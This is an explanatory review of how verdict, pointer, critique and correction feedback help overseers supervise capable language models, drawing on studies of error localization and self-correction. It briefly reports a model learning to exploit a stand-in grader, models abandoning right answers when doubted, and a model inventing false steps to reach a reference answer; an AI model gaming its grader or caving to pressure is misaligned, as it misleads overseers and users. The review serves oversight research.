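# Attention-directing feedback and verdict feedback in the oversight of capable AI models

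## Two kinds of feedback: where to look and whether the answer is right

A supervisor can give an AI model two kinds of feedback. Verdict feedback is only a judgment of whether an answer is right or how good it is. Attention-directing feedback marks a place, such as one step of a calculation, and leaves the model to work out what, if anything, is wrong with it. Teachers use both, and education research has its own names for them. *Focus on Formative Feedback* (Shute, 2008) lists verification of accuracy, explanation of the correct answer and hints among the types of feedback. The comparison now matters in practice for AI because much of the training of current models relies on verdicts, while the models do more and more work that their supervisors cannot easily grade.

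A small example shows the difference. Someone asks a language model how many whole numbers from 1 to 600 are divisible by 3 or by 5 but not by 4. The model replies in 12 steps:

1. Count the numbers divisible by 3 or 5, then take away those also divisible by 4.
2. 600 ÷ 3 = 200, so 200 numbers are divisible by 3.
3. 600 ÷ 5 = 120, so 120 numbers are divisible by 5.
4. 200 + 120 = 320, so 320 numbers are divisible by 3 or 5.
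5. Numbers divisible by both 3 and 4 are the multiples of 12.
6. 600 ÷ 12 = 50.
7. Numbers divisible by both 5 and 4 are the multiples of 20.
8. 600 ÷ 20 = 30.
9. Numbers divisible by 3, 4 and 5 are the multiples of 60.
10. 600 ÷ 60 = 10.
11. 50 + 30 − 10 = 70 numbers to take away.
12. 320 − 70 = 250.

The right answer is 210. Step 4 counts the 40 multiples of 15 twice, once among the multiples of 3 and once among the multiples of 5. Nothing else is wrong, and step 11 includes the kind of subtraction that step 4 leaves out.

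The overseer, the person or system that gives the feedback, can respond to this in several ways. "Wrong", "3 out of 10" and "the other model's answer was better" are verdicts, which rate the answer and add nothing about its content. "Check step 4" is a pointer, which marks a place but doesn't identify the fault or supply a replacement. An overseer can also point to a phrase, a region of a photograph or a feature of a model's internal activity. "Step 4 counts some numbers twice, so your total is too high" is a critique, written feedback that usually combines a pointer with a diagnosis and often reveals a verdict as well. "Step 4 should read 200 + 120 − 40 = 280, which makes the answer 210" is a correction, which supplies the right content so that the model only has to copy it.

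### Overseers who know less than the model

An overseer grading the answer 250 has to know that it should be 210, or at least know how to find out. Writing "check step 4" only requires noticing that the step adds two groups and that nobody has asked whether they overlap, which someone who couldn't finish the problem might still notice. Overseers may therefore still be able to point to steps worth checking when a model is more capable than they are and they can only guess whether its answer is right.

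This matters for scalable oversight, which *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) describes as the question of how to supervise models whose capabilities may surpass those of humans. But it is still a conjecture, and there is little evidence for the overseer's half of it. For *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) recruited annotators without any expertise to mark the first mistake in model-written solutions to four kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects. At least three people read each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly, scoring between 0.979 and 0.998 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. But the researchers had picked these puzzles partly because spotting the mistakes takes no expertise, and the same annotators could presumably have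 graded the final answers too. Testing the conjecture requires a task where people can point to where the model should look but cannot judge whether its answer is right.

Grading is sometimes easy. An overseer can run a program against a set of tests and get a verdict without understanding the code. Grading is harder for what Ye and Benton call "fuzzy" tasks, such as writing fiction or planning research, where no such test exists and expert judgement is scarce. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write short stories. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, played the human expert, and a cheaper stand-in grader learned to imitate its judgements. When the stand-in learned only from the expert's scores, the writing model learned to exploit it within 200 training steps of every update, getting high scores for stories the expert would not rate highly. A stand-in that learned from the same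 volume of full written assessments was much harder to exploit. An expert's written feedback therefore contains useful information that the score leaves out. However, the assessments contained much besides pointers to where to look, and the expert was more capable than the model it supervised. The experiment is therefore evidence about supervision when expertise is scarce, but it doesn't test supervision by a weaker overseer.

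Pointers may also matter less as models improve, because a capable model told only that its answer is wrong can go back through its work and find the error itself. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of giving a model five attempts at a programming task: five independent tries, or up to five tries in sequence with a bare failure notice after each unsuccessful one. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason about why its code had failed, the notices raised the share of tasks solved by 17 to 26 percentage points. For DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash, they changed it by at most 3.3 points.

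A model's ability to find its own faults also depends on the kind of fault. Yen and colleagues tested six models on specialist reasoning tasks in which a solution must meet requirements that the model does not see. Failure notices added only about 1 point on average. Although a model can recheck the logic of a program, it cannot look for a breach of a rule it does not know about. If pointers remain useful for strong models, it will probably be on tasks like these.

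### Help with one answer and learning that lasts

Suppose the pointer works and the model changes 250 to 210. This is immediate help, meaning that the feedback improved the answer it was about, but it doesn't show that the model has learned anything. Transfer means improvement on new problems after the feedback is withdrawn. Transfer is near if the model allows for the overlap unprompted when it next counts the numbers up to 900 that are divisible by 4 or 7, and far if it starts to notice double counting in a company's accounts.

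Feedback can reach a model through its context or through training. The context is the text the model processes while composing a reply. An overseer can add feedback to it, and the model can use that feedback for as long as it stays there. A new conversation starts without the feedback, because the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behavior, have not changed. In training, developers use the feedback to change the weights.

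Developers usually train models on verdicts through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a reward (often just 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail), and training adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the higher-reward ones more likely.

A model trained with written feedback can become better at using that feedback while barely improving without it. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the most obvious training setup in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. The model made an attempt, read written feedback, and tried again, and ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded both attempts. Second attempts improved, but first attempts, which the model makes before it has any feedback to read, barely did. Strong results on revised answers are therefore not evidence that the gains transfer to answers given without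 feedback, even when the feedback was part of the training.

### How much information each message carries

Information theory gives a rough measure of what a verdict and a pointer are worth. An event of probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits when it happens, so rare news carries more than expected news. If a model is right with probability *p*, a right-or-wrong verdict carries on average

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

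The essay *bits per sample*, on Dwarkesh Patel's website, uses this formula to show when a model can learn most from training on verdicts. The maximum is 1 bit, for a model that is right half the time. The figure falls towards zero for a model that nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, because the verdict is predictable.

If a model is right 90% of the time, a verdict of "wrong" carries 3.32 bits of information and a verdict of "right" carries 0.15. The average is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15, or about 0.47 bits per answer.

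Now add the place. If any of 12 steps is equally likely to be the faulty one, naming it carries log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. That looks like a large advantage for the pointer, and on a failed answer it is one. But the overseer has a faulty step to name only once in ten answers, so the average comes to about 0.36 bits per answer, a little less than the verdict. The balance depends on how often the model fails:

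| Model is right | Verdict, bits per answer | Faulty step, bits per answer | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 0.47 | 3.23 | 3.70 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.79 | 2.79 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1.44 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

With 12 steps, then, the location of a fault carries more information than the verdict only if the model fails more than about one answer in five. Longer tasks shift the balance back toward location, because the information in a location grows with the number of places where the fault could be, while a verdict carries no more on a long task than on a short one. Picking out one action among a thousand equally likely ones carries about 10 bits. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* guesses that a model might write a million tokens (words or parts of words) in attempting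 a task that takes a person about an hour and a half. A pass-or-fail result then gives less than 1 bit per million tokens.

These figures for the pointer are upper limits, because they assume that a model told only that it failed would consider every step equally likely to be at fault. Suppose it instead assigns 90% probability to step 4 and spreads the rest evenly over the other eleven. A pointer to step 4 then carries only about 0.15 bits. A pointer to any other step carries about 6.8 bits, but if the model's probabilities are accurate, that happens in only one failure in ten, so the average is about 0.8 bits instead of 3.6. As with Sonnet and its failed programs, a pointer adds less when the model is better at locating its own faults.

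The table also does not show how fast a model learns. In *LoRA Without Regret*, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines estimated that the common form of reinforcement learning takes in about 1 bit per attempt, however large the model. They ran it on roughly 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which by this estimate supplied at most about 320,000 bits. Training a small add-on of 3 million weights worked as well as training all 8 billion of the model's weights, as one would expect if there was so little to absorb. The researchers treat the estimate as an upper bound that may hold only for this family of algorithms.

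Yet training on these few bits works quickly. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), which its author labels speculative, points out that reinforcement learning can bring strong gains in as few as ten training steps, which would be very hard to believe from the bit count alone. It suggests that this happens because a verdict's few bits all concern success at the task, whereas most of what a model absorbs from ordinary text has little to do with any particular task. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) also allows, in theory, for the opposite case, in which feedback identifies the best action but reveals little about the reward.

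The same caution applies to pointers. The 3.6 bits in "check step 4" are all about this solution, and the next problem will have a different step 4, or none. Those bits help with later problems only if the model connects the location with the type of error it made there.

### The verdict hidden in a pointer

The verdict and the place, treated so far as separate messages, tend to arrive together in practice. People seldom ask for a second look at a step they are happy with, so "look at step 4", coming after an answer, implies that something is wrong. If the overseer points only after failures, a pointer always means that the answer was wrong. For the model that is right 90% of the time, the pointer then provides the full 0.83 bits in the last column of the table, and more than half of that information is the verdict. A model could therefore improve after such pointers without using the place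 at all.

Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, measured how strongly models react to a hint of doubt. They put 200 mathematics and reasoning questions to four models and followed each answer, right or wrong, with a fixed challenge that added no information and did not indicate where to look. The question "Are you sure?", which only implies a verdict, led GPT-5.2 to abandon 72 of its 133 right answers and correct only 6 of its wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro abandoned 2 of its 169 right answers. When told explicitly "You are wrong!", Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 93 of its 131 right answers, compared with 9 under the milder question, while GPT-5.2 abandoned 30, compared with 72.

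This makes the effect of a pointer hard to measure. An implied verdict affects some models a great deal and others hardly at all, and it can affect a model more than an explicit verdict does, so researchers can't subtract a standard amount to correct for it. Many experiments also have this problem by design. For instance, Yen and colleagues' tests give feedback only after failed attempts, so every critique also tells the model that its attempt failed.

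The remedy is to vary the two signals independently, which gives four conditions:

| | No verdict | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No pointer | "Please go over your solution again." | "Your answer is wrong. Please go over your solution again." |
| Pointer | "Please go over your solution again, especially step 4." | "Your answer is wrong. Please go over your solution again, especially step 4." |

All four conditions include a request for another attempt, because a second try can help by itself. To illustrate the design with invented numbers, suppose a model repairs 10% of its wrong answers when simply asked to try again, 30% after a verdict, 35% after a pointer, and 38% after both. The pointer adds 25 points to the plain request, but only 8 when the model is also told that it is wrong (the right-hand column), so most of the pointer's apparent effect came from the verdict it implied.

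The experiment should also include right answers, with "right" as the verdict in conditions that give one and pointers to sound steps in conditions that give pointers. Otherwise a model may learn that a pointer always means the answer is wrong, and researchers won't see how many right answers it abandons. Researchers can then score every condition on both the revised answer and new problems without feedback, since the feedback that most improves the revision may not be the feedback that helps on new problems. Full versions of this design are rare, though one experiment with physics students tests all four conditions.

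### Marking the wrong place on purpose

A pointer may improve results in both columns for reasons unrelated to the place it marks. It might prompt more effort, or cause the model to redo part of its work and reach the right answer by chance. A wrong-pointer control tests for this by adding a condition in which the marked place is random or irrelevant. If the wrong pointer "especially step 9" helps as much as the correct pointer "especially step 4", the location isn't contributing to the improvement.

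Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, examined systems that answer questions about pictures. Earlier researchers had trained such systems to rely on the image regions that people consider relevant, and accuracy on a demanding test had risen sharply. With one of these methods, Shrestha and colleagues obtained 48.2%, against 40.1% for a system without the extra training. When they repeated the training with regions that people considered irrelevant, accuracy was 48.0%, and with random regions it was 48.1%. The extra training helped, apparently by making the system rely less on answers it had learned to give without using the picture, but which regions the training emphasized made no measurable difference to accuracy.

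Tyen and colleagues ran the same kind of check on written reasoning and found stronger support for pointing to the error. They had a language model redo one step of a faulty solution and continue from there. In a word-sorting task with solutions of about 12 steps, going back to the true first mistake repaired 23.5% of the wrong answers, compared with 11.8% for going back to a random step. Knowing the location therefore repaired about twice as many answers. Going back to a random step still repaired some, partly because it sometimes hit the faulty step by luck and partly because it gave the model another chance.

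A false pointer can also do harm by drawing attention away from the real fault, so a control with false pointers cannot replace a condition with no pointer. If misdirected learners do worse than learners given no pointer, comparing true pointers with false ones overstates how much the true ones help.

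## Telling a language model which step of its reasoning is wrong

The word-sorting comparison between the true first mistake and a random step was one of five that Tyen and colleagues ran in 2023. They wanted to test separately how well a model finds a mistake in a piece of reasoning and how well it repairs one that someone else has found. The language models of the time were poor at finding mistakes and much better at repairing them, so they concluded that finding the mistake was the main bottleneck in self-correction. Those models are now long out of date, but researchers still use the method, and later studies have tested whether the conclusion holds for newer models.

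### A collection of marked mistakes

The researchers built a dataset called BIG-Bench Mistake. It contains 2,186 step-by-step solutions that PaLM 2, a Google model, wrote for five kinds of puzzle: sorting words, tracking shuffled objects, logical deduction, multi-step arithmetic, and completing sequences of brackets (known as Dyck languages). Each solution's label gives the position of its first mistake or records that it has none. The labels don't cover later mistakes, because these may follow from the first. People labeled the solutions for four of the tasks, and a program labeled those for the bracket sequences.

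Five models then tried to find the mistakes. An answer counted as correct only if it named the exact step, or correctly reported that there was no mistake. GPT-4 had the best overall accuracy, 52.87%, when asked about each step in turn. The large version of PaLM 2, which had written the solutions, reached at most 24.65%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo reached at most 14.78%.

The results behind these averages varied widely by task. When GPT-4 reasoned at length about each step before judging it, it scored 90.67% on shuffled objects and 10.33% on logical deduction. False alarms may explain part of the gap, since Tyen and colleagues found that models objected to sound solutions more often when they made more separate judgments about each one.

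### Redoing the marked step

To test repair on its own, the researchers took the location of each mistake from the labels and had PaLM 2 rework its own solutions. They called the procedure backtracking:

1. The model writes a solution with the randomness in its word choice turned off.
2. The label supplies the position of the first mistake. If there is none, the solution stands.
3. The software keeps the steps before the mistake and discards the rest. The model writes the next step again, this time with randomness turned on.
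4. If the new step is identical to the old one, the software tries again, up to eight times in all.
5. With the new step in place, the model writes the remaining steps, again without randomness.

Nobody tells the model what the mistake is, or even that it made one. The software uses the mistake's location to decide where to cut the reasoning. The model then sees only the original prompt and its own steps before the cut, as if it were solving the problem for the first time. Because it never sees the pointer, it can't infer a verdict from it, as it could from a comment like "check step 4". For the same reason, the experiment doesn't show whether a model can make good use of a pointer that it reads.

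The table gives the results for true and random locations. "Repaired" is the share of wrong answers that became right, and "spoiled" is the share of right answers that became wrong.

| Task | Steps per solution | Repaired, true location | Repaired, random location | Spoiled, true location | Spoiled, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 11.7 | 23.53% | 11.76% | 11.11% | 15.56% |
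| Tracking shuffled objects | 5.4 | 43.92% | 20.39% | 6.67% | 6.67% |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 36.86% | 21.57% | 11.43% | 13.33% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 5.0 | 18.04% | 10.59% | 0% | 8.89% |
| Bracket sequences | 24.5 | 18.06% | 5.16% | 6.82% | 15.91% |

In every task, the model corrected more wrong answers when told the true location of its error than when told a random one. On shuffled objects, it corrected 43.92% of wrong answers with the true location and 20.39% with a random location. The advantage was proportionally largest for bracket sequences, which had the longest solutions. There the model corrected 3.5 times as many answers with the true location, compared with about twice as many in the other tasks. A random choice among 24 steps is seldom right, so knowing the true location helps more.

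Even with the true location of the mistake, most wrong answers stayed wrong in every task. When the model rewrites that step, the new step may also be wrong, or the model may make a new mistake later.

### When backtracking does more harm than good

Redoing a faulty step can spoil a right answer, because a solution can contain a mistake and still end correctly. In one example from the dataset, the model has to sort "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity". It leaves out "hypochlorite" in its fourth step, then lists all four words in the right order in its fifth. The pointer to step 4 is accurate, but the final answer is already correct, so redoing the step can't improve it and could make it wrong.

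Whether backtracking helps overall therefore depends on how often the model is right to begin with. Suppose it is right with probability *a*, and backtracking repairs a share *g* of wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of right ones. Then

new accuracy = *a* + *g*(1 − *a*) − *sa*.

This is an improvement only if *g*(1 − *a*) is greater than *sa*, or equivalently if *a* is below *g* / (*g* + *s*). For shuffled objects with the true location, the break-even point is 0.4392 / (0.4392 + 0.0667), or about 87%. A model that starts at 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, while one that starts at 99% would fall to 92.8%. The break-even points are about 68% for word sorting, 73% for bracket sequences and 76% for logical deduction. Arithmetic has no break-even point because backtracking to the true location spoiled no right answers.

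These figures are rough. The spoiling rate for shuffled objects is based on 45 right answers, of which 3 went wrong. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 1.4% to 18.3%, which puts the break-even point between 71% and 97%. The calculation also assumes that the two rates stay the same as a model improves, although a better model probably makes different mistakes.

If an overseer can give a reliable verdict on which answers are wrong, the software can backtrack only on those, and backtracking can't lower accuracy however good the model is. For a model that is already right 99% of the time, this verdict matters more than knowing where the mistake is. Without the verdict, repaired answers would raise the model's accuracy by less than half a percentage point, while spoiled answers would lower it by more than six.

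### How accurate the pointer has to be

In practice, someone or something has to find the mistake, and will sometimes point to the wrong step. Tyen and colleagues simulated this by giving the true location some of the time and a wrong one otherwise. For most tasks, the repair rate exceeded the spoiling rate once the pointer was right about 60 to 70% of the time. That is enough to produce a net gain for a model that gets half its answers right. By the break-even formula, a more accurate model needs a larger gap between the two rates, and so probably a more accurate pointer.

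The researchers then trained a small version of PaLM 2 to find mistakes, each time training it on four of the tasks and testing it on the fifth. It did better than asking the large PaLM 2 on four of the five tasks, but its accuracy ranged from 6% on logical deduction to 37.67% on shuffled objects, well below what backtracking needed. GPT-4's 90.67% on shuffled objects would have been high enough for that task, so even in 2023 the difficulty of finding mistakes limited backtracking more on some tasks than on others.

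A poor hint about where an error is can also be worse than no hint. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) had three models identify the faulty step in their own wrong solutions to school mathematics problems, then correct the solutions using that location as a hint. GPT-3.5 repaired 15.5% of its errors with the hint, compared with 26.8% when asked only to check its work. For Claude 3 Haiku, the figures were 12.8% and 29.1%. A DeepSeek model did better with the hint, repairing 8 errors instead of 5, but it had only 30 errors to repair. Li suggests that the locations may have been wrong or may have led the models to stick to their earlier reasoning.

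### Finding errors with the answer in hand

A model may miss a mistake because it doesn't know how to solve the problem. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) tested this by giving models the reference solution. The study used two sets of wrong solutions to mathematics problems. The harder set came from PRM800K, a dataset associated with process supervision, which trains models on judgments of individual steps. The table shows how often four of the six models named the first faulty step in the harder set, where random guessing scores 9.52%. In the last column, the model first rewrote the reference solution to follow the approach of the faulty one.

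| Model | Solves the problems itself | Finds the step unaided | With the reference solution | With a corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.22% | 39.29% | 43.72% | 49.40% |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 85.36% | 42.51% | 49.69% | 51.13% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 69.76% | 24.12% | 39.54% | 47.86% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 87.34% | 21.86% | 28.50% | 21.47% |

The reference solution helped, but even the best model missed about half of the mistakes. One difficulty was matching up two solutions that used different methods, which is why a corrected version of the flawed solution usually helped more.

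Skill at solving problems was only weakly related to skill at finding errors. Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model specialized in mathematics, solved the most problems but was the worst at locating mistakes. When it rewrote a faulty solution, it often left the first mistake uncorrected and added false steps later to reach the reference answer.

More recent models still struggle to find errors in solutions to hard problems. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answer difficult physics questions, and collected 237 solutions, of which 107 contained an error. They then asked eight models, from the fairly small Qwen3-32B to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to find the first false step. On average, the models identified it exactly in 26.1% of the flawed solutions, and in 37.9% when they also had the correct answer.

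The correct answer amounts to a verdict, since a model can compare it with the answer in the solution. It helped models detect that a solution was wrong more than it helped them find where. The share of flawed solutions in which models marked no error fell from 38.3% to 16.5%, but the share in which they marked a step after the first error rose from 20.9% to 34.7%. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) explains that a faulty step can look plausible until its consequences appear later, which makes it easy to mark a step that comes too late. Length also makes the first error harder to find. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which tests models on records of AI agents using tools, accuracy at naming the first error fell by 10.8 to 21.7 percentage points on the longest quarter of the records.

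A false verdict can also lead a model to blame the wrong step. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven of the models a wrong reference answer that matched the wrong answer in the solution. In 177 cases, a model had named the exact faulty step before it saw any reference answer. After seeing the false confirmation, it accepted the solution in 98 of those cases. They also gave models a wrong reference answer that contradicted a sound solution. This led to 199 new objections, 165 of which blamed a correct step inside the reasoning.

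The low scores partly reflect the difficulty of the task, which people also found hard. In a pilot study, six annotators read 18 of the physics solutions. Pairs agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 85.9% of the time on whether the reasoning contained an error, but only 43.4% of the time on which step contained the first error. The models did better on the 19 flawed solutions where the human and AI labelers all chose the step given in the final label, naming that step 38.2% of the time unaided and 63.2% of the time when given the correct answer.

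This disagreement also bears on whether an overseer might be able to point to a problem in work they cannot grade. The annotators for BIG-Bench Mistake agreed almost perfectly, but on simple puzzles. In the physics study, a reference answer made grading easy, while locating the error took expertise and still left room for dispute. An overseer could point to a step worth checking without being sure that it is the first false one, but backtracking needs the first false step or an earlier one.

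### Letting a model find its own mistake

In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) report better results from models that look for errors in their own reasoning. They had eight models, with 3 billion to 120 billion weights, write solutions one step at a time, each a single observation, calculation or deduction. When an answer was wrong, the software numbered the steps, told the model the answer was wrong, and asked it for the first step it couldn't justify. The model then resumed from just before that step, and the cycle repeated until the answer was right, up to ten times.

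One example shows why locating the error correctly matters. Qwen 2.5 32B had to find the distance between two parallel lines. In step 3 it used a method that doesn't give the distance, and it got the wrong answer. It first identified step 4 as the error, so step 3 stayed in place and the next attempt also failed. On the second round it identified step 3, switched methods, and got the right answer, 7.

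Across six sets of mathematics, science and commonsense questions, this procedure raised average accuracy by 15 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers also tested a version in which the model saw the same solution as continuous text and had to quote where the error began. With numbered thoughts, the models cut the solution at or before the first mistake 36 to 90% of the time, compared with 17 to 67% for continuous text. Three Claude models determined the location of the first mistake by consensus, and all three agreed 68% of the time.

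Much of the benefit of numbering steps seems to be that it gives models a reliable way to indicate where the error is. When models had to quote the error, 26.9% of their attempts were unusable, for instance because the quoted words did not appear in the solution, compared with 0.8% when the steps were numbered. Numbering also somewhat improved the judgment of the five largest models (two Qwen, two GPT-OSS and one Llama). Among attempts that were usable in both versions, these models pointed too late 25% of the time with numbers and 30% without.

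The gain of 15 to 31 points also overstates the value of knowing the location. A model with up to ten more attempts, and a reliable verdict after each, will get some answers right by chance, especially on multiple-choice questions. The experiment had no condition in which the model restarted from a random step, so it can't show how much of the gain came from knowing the location. Attempts that restarted before the first mistake succeeded 2.7 times as often as attempts that left it in place. This is good evidence that location matters, although the mistakes that are easiest to find may also be the easiest to fix.

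The feedback described so far helps the model with one answer but does not carry over to the next problem. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the idea to training, where the model identifies its own first wrong step and tries again from there.

### Is finding the mistake still the bottleneck?

Recent models can probably find most mistakes in solutions to simple puzzles. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (Sayana, Todi and Jash, 2026) includes a task in which Gemini 2.5 Flash had to find the first mistake in a solution to a bracket puzzle. It succeeded 63% of the time with a basic prompt and 91% with a prompt that another model had learned to write, which set out a systematic check of each step. GPT-4's best score on the bracket sequences in BIG-Bench Mistake was 44.33%. Gemini was tested on fewer than 50 items,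 and they were not the ones GPT-4 was given, but the improvement is large, and much of it came from telling the model how to check.

On harder problems, models often fail to find the mistake, as the physics results show. Before looking for a mistake, a model correcting its own work has to recognize that its answer is wrong, and Samanta and colleagues consider this the remaining bottleneck. When their models had to judge their own answers, most of the gains disappeared. In the best version of the system, GPT-OSS-120B still gained 22 points and GPT-OSS-20B gained 16, but none of the other six models gained more than 4. GPT-OSS-120B was also the best judge of its own first answers, catching 85% of the wrong ones and accepting 96% of the right ones. Qwen 2.5 7B, which gained nothing, caught 35% of its wrong answers.

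Even for the two GPT-OSS models, it is unclear whether going back to a particular step helped. Samanta and colleagues also tested a method in which the model critiques its solution and then rewrites all of it. Backtracking beat this method by only 2.4 points for GPT-OSS-120B and 1.1 points for GPT-OSS-20B, and both differences were small enough to be due to chance. A model that can act on its own critique may have little need for software that preserves its opening steps.

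A model's ability to repair errors can also limit how much feedback helps. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini its own wrong solutions to mathematics problems and told it that they were wrong. In some conditions they also marked the faulty passages, so the comparison isolates the effect of giving the location. With the verdict alone, the model repaired 8.5% of its answers on the first try and 16.9% within three tries. With the errors marked as accurately as the researchers could manage, using labels from stronger models, it repaired 14.4% on the first try and 20.3% within three. The benefit of marking the errors therefore shrank from 5.9 percentage points to 3.4 as the model had more attempts, and about four in five answers were still wrong after three tries even with the errors marked.

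## Giving current models a verdict, a named problem or a fix

Besides marking a place in an answer, feedback can name the problem or state the fix. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 varied how much the feedback revealed while leaving the models' weights unchanged. They therefore measure how much feedback helps with the current answer, not whether training would make any gain last.

### Five tries with feedback in between

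A model that gets feedback also gets another try, so Yen and colleagues needed a measure that separates the two. The usual measure, Pass@K, is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of K independent attempts. Their measure, Seq@K, is the share it solves within K attempts when it receives feedback after each failure and can see its earlier attempts. For a single task,

Pass@K = 1 − (1 − *p*)^K

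Seq@K = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*_K),

where *p* is the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds and *p*ₜ is the chance that attempt *t* succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed. Suppose a fresh attempt succeeds 20% of the time. Five independent attempts then solve the task 67% of the time. If feedback raises the chance to 40% on every attempt after the first, the figure is 90%. If the model ignores the feedback and its earlier attempts, the two measures are equal.

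A Seq@K score means little unless the reader knows what feedback the model received. In the coding evaluations, the model received either a bare verdict or a message about one or two of the tests its program had failed. For each of these tests, the message gave the function's input, the expected output and the actual output. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within five attempts on two sets of programming problems.

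| Model | MBPP Pro, independent | MBPP Pro, verdict | MBPP Pro, test details | HumanEval Pro, independent | HumanEval Pro, verdict | HumanEval Pro, test details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7 | 80.7 | 98.5 | 35.8 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.6 | 62.2 | 97.8 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 89.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.3 | 58.5 | 77.0 | 34.2 | 37.5 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 45.2 | 48.1 | 67.4 | 32.5 | 32.5 | 45.8 |

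Sonnet gained the most from the verdict, Gemini gained 8 to 10 points, and the other two models' scores barely changed. No condition showed the earlier attempts without a verdict, so some of the gain may come from seeing the attempts.

A failed test shows which input the program gets wrong and leaves the model to find the faulty line. It also supplies the right output for that input, so it is partly a correction. On HumanEval Pro, adding these details to the verdict raised Gemini's score by 56 points, Sonnet's by 36, DeepSeek's by 20 and Qwen's by 13. DeepSeek and Qwen, which got almost nothing from the verdict and so apparently could not find the fault themselves, gained the least from the details. On MBPP Pro, Sonnet gained only 18 points, but by then it had almost no tasks left to solve. The feedback seems to help most when a model cannot find the fault alone but can repair it once shown,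 and Gemini 3 Flash fits that description best.

Qwen struggled partly because it often did not act on feedback. In coding, 48% of its revised attempts were identical to the previous attempt, while Sonnet and Gemini never resubmitted the same code. In one task, the tests called a function whose name appeared in the feedback but not in the instructions. Yen and colleagues left this task out of the scores because its instructions were defective. Sonnet renamed its function and passed on the second attempt. Qwen submitted the same code three times, then pointed out the mismatch in its fourth attempt but kept the old name.

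### When the model cannot see the requirements

In the specialist reasoning tasks, where a verdict barely helped, the hidden requirements are listed in a rubric. In one task, the model plays a strength coach for women, and a member of a men's netball team asks for a training plan. The rubric requires the model to refuse and to state the user's gender as the reason. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused five times but always cited the team instead, so it failed every time.

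Yen and colleagues took the requirements that each model's first attempt failed and calculated what percentage its best later attempt met. They compared independent attempts, attempts made after a verdict, and attempts made after a critique from a language model, which could see the rubric in some cases but not in others. Some critics with the rubric gave direct instructions, and others only asked probing questions.

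| Model | Independent attempts | Verdict | Critique without rubric | Critique with rubric | Form of the critique with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37.2 | 36.9 | 26.0 | 77.1 | Instructions |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.4 | 39.7 | 37.4 | 76.1 | Instructions |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39.1 | 33.9 | 44.0 | 74.6 | Questions |
| Qwen3.6 Max | 37.9 | 34.8 | 30.7 | 72.2 | Questions |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.8 | 28.5 | 42.0 | 69.8 | Questions |
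| All five | 36.5 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 73.8 | |

Fresh attempts met more than a third of the failed requirements without any feedback. Attempts given a verdict did no better (a difference of −2.1 points, 95% confidence interval −11.5 to +5.8). Critiques did no better either when they came from a language model that could write fluently but was not given the rubric, and so was not told what the answer lacked. This is a bad sign for overseers who don't know enough to grade the answer.

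The model fixed twice as many failed requirements when the critique was written with the rubric. This fits the idea that feedback helps most when the model cannot find the problem itself. But the critic knew both the requirements and which ones the answer had failed, and either could have produced the gain.

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating the two. It contains 1,000 problems in law, mathematics, the humanities and other fields, each with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions. An answer counted as successful only if it satisfied every item. Models revised their answers over five rounds with no feedback, with the complete checklist but not which items they had failed, or with only the failed items. The table gives the percentage of successful answers after the final round.

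| Model | No feedback | Complete checklist | Failed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.3 | 75.8 | 94.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 |

The complete checklist is the same for every answer to a problem, so it gives no verdict and doesn't point to anything in particular. Yet it accounts for about two thirds of the total gain for both models. Knowing which items failed accounts for the rest, around 20 points. Much of the benefit of feedback on such tasks may therefore come from learning the grading criteria.

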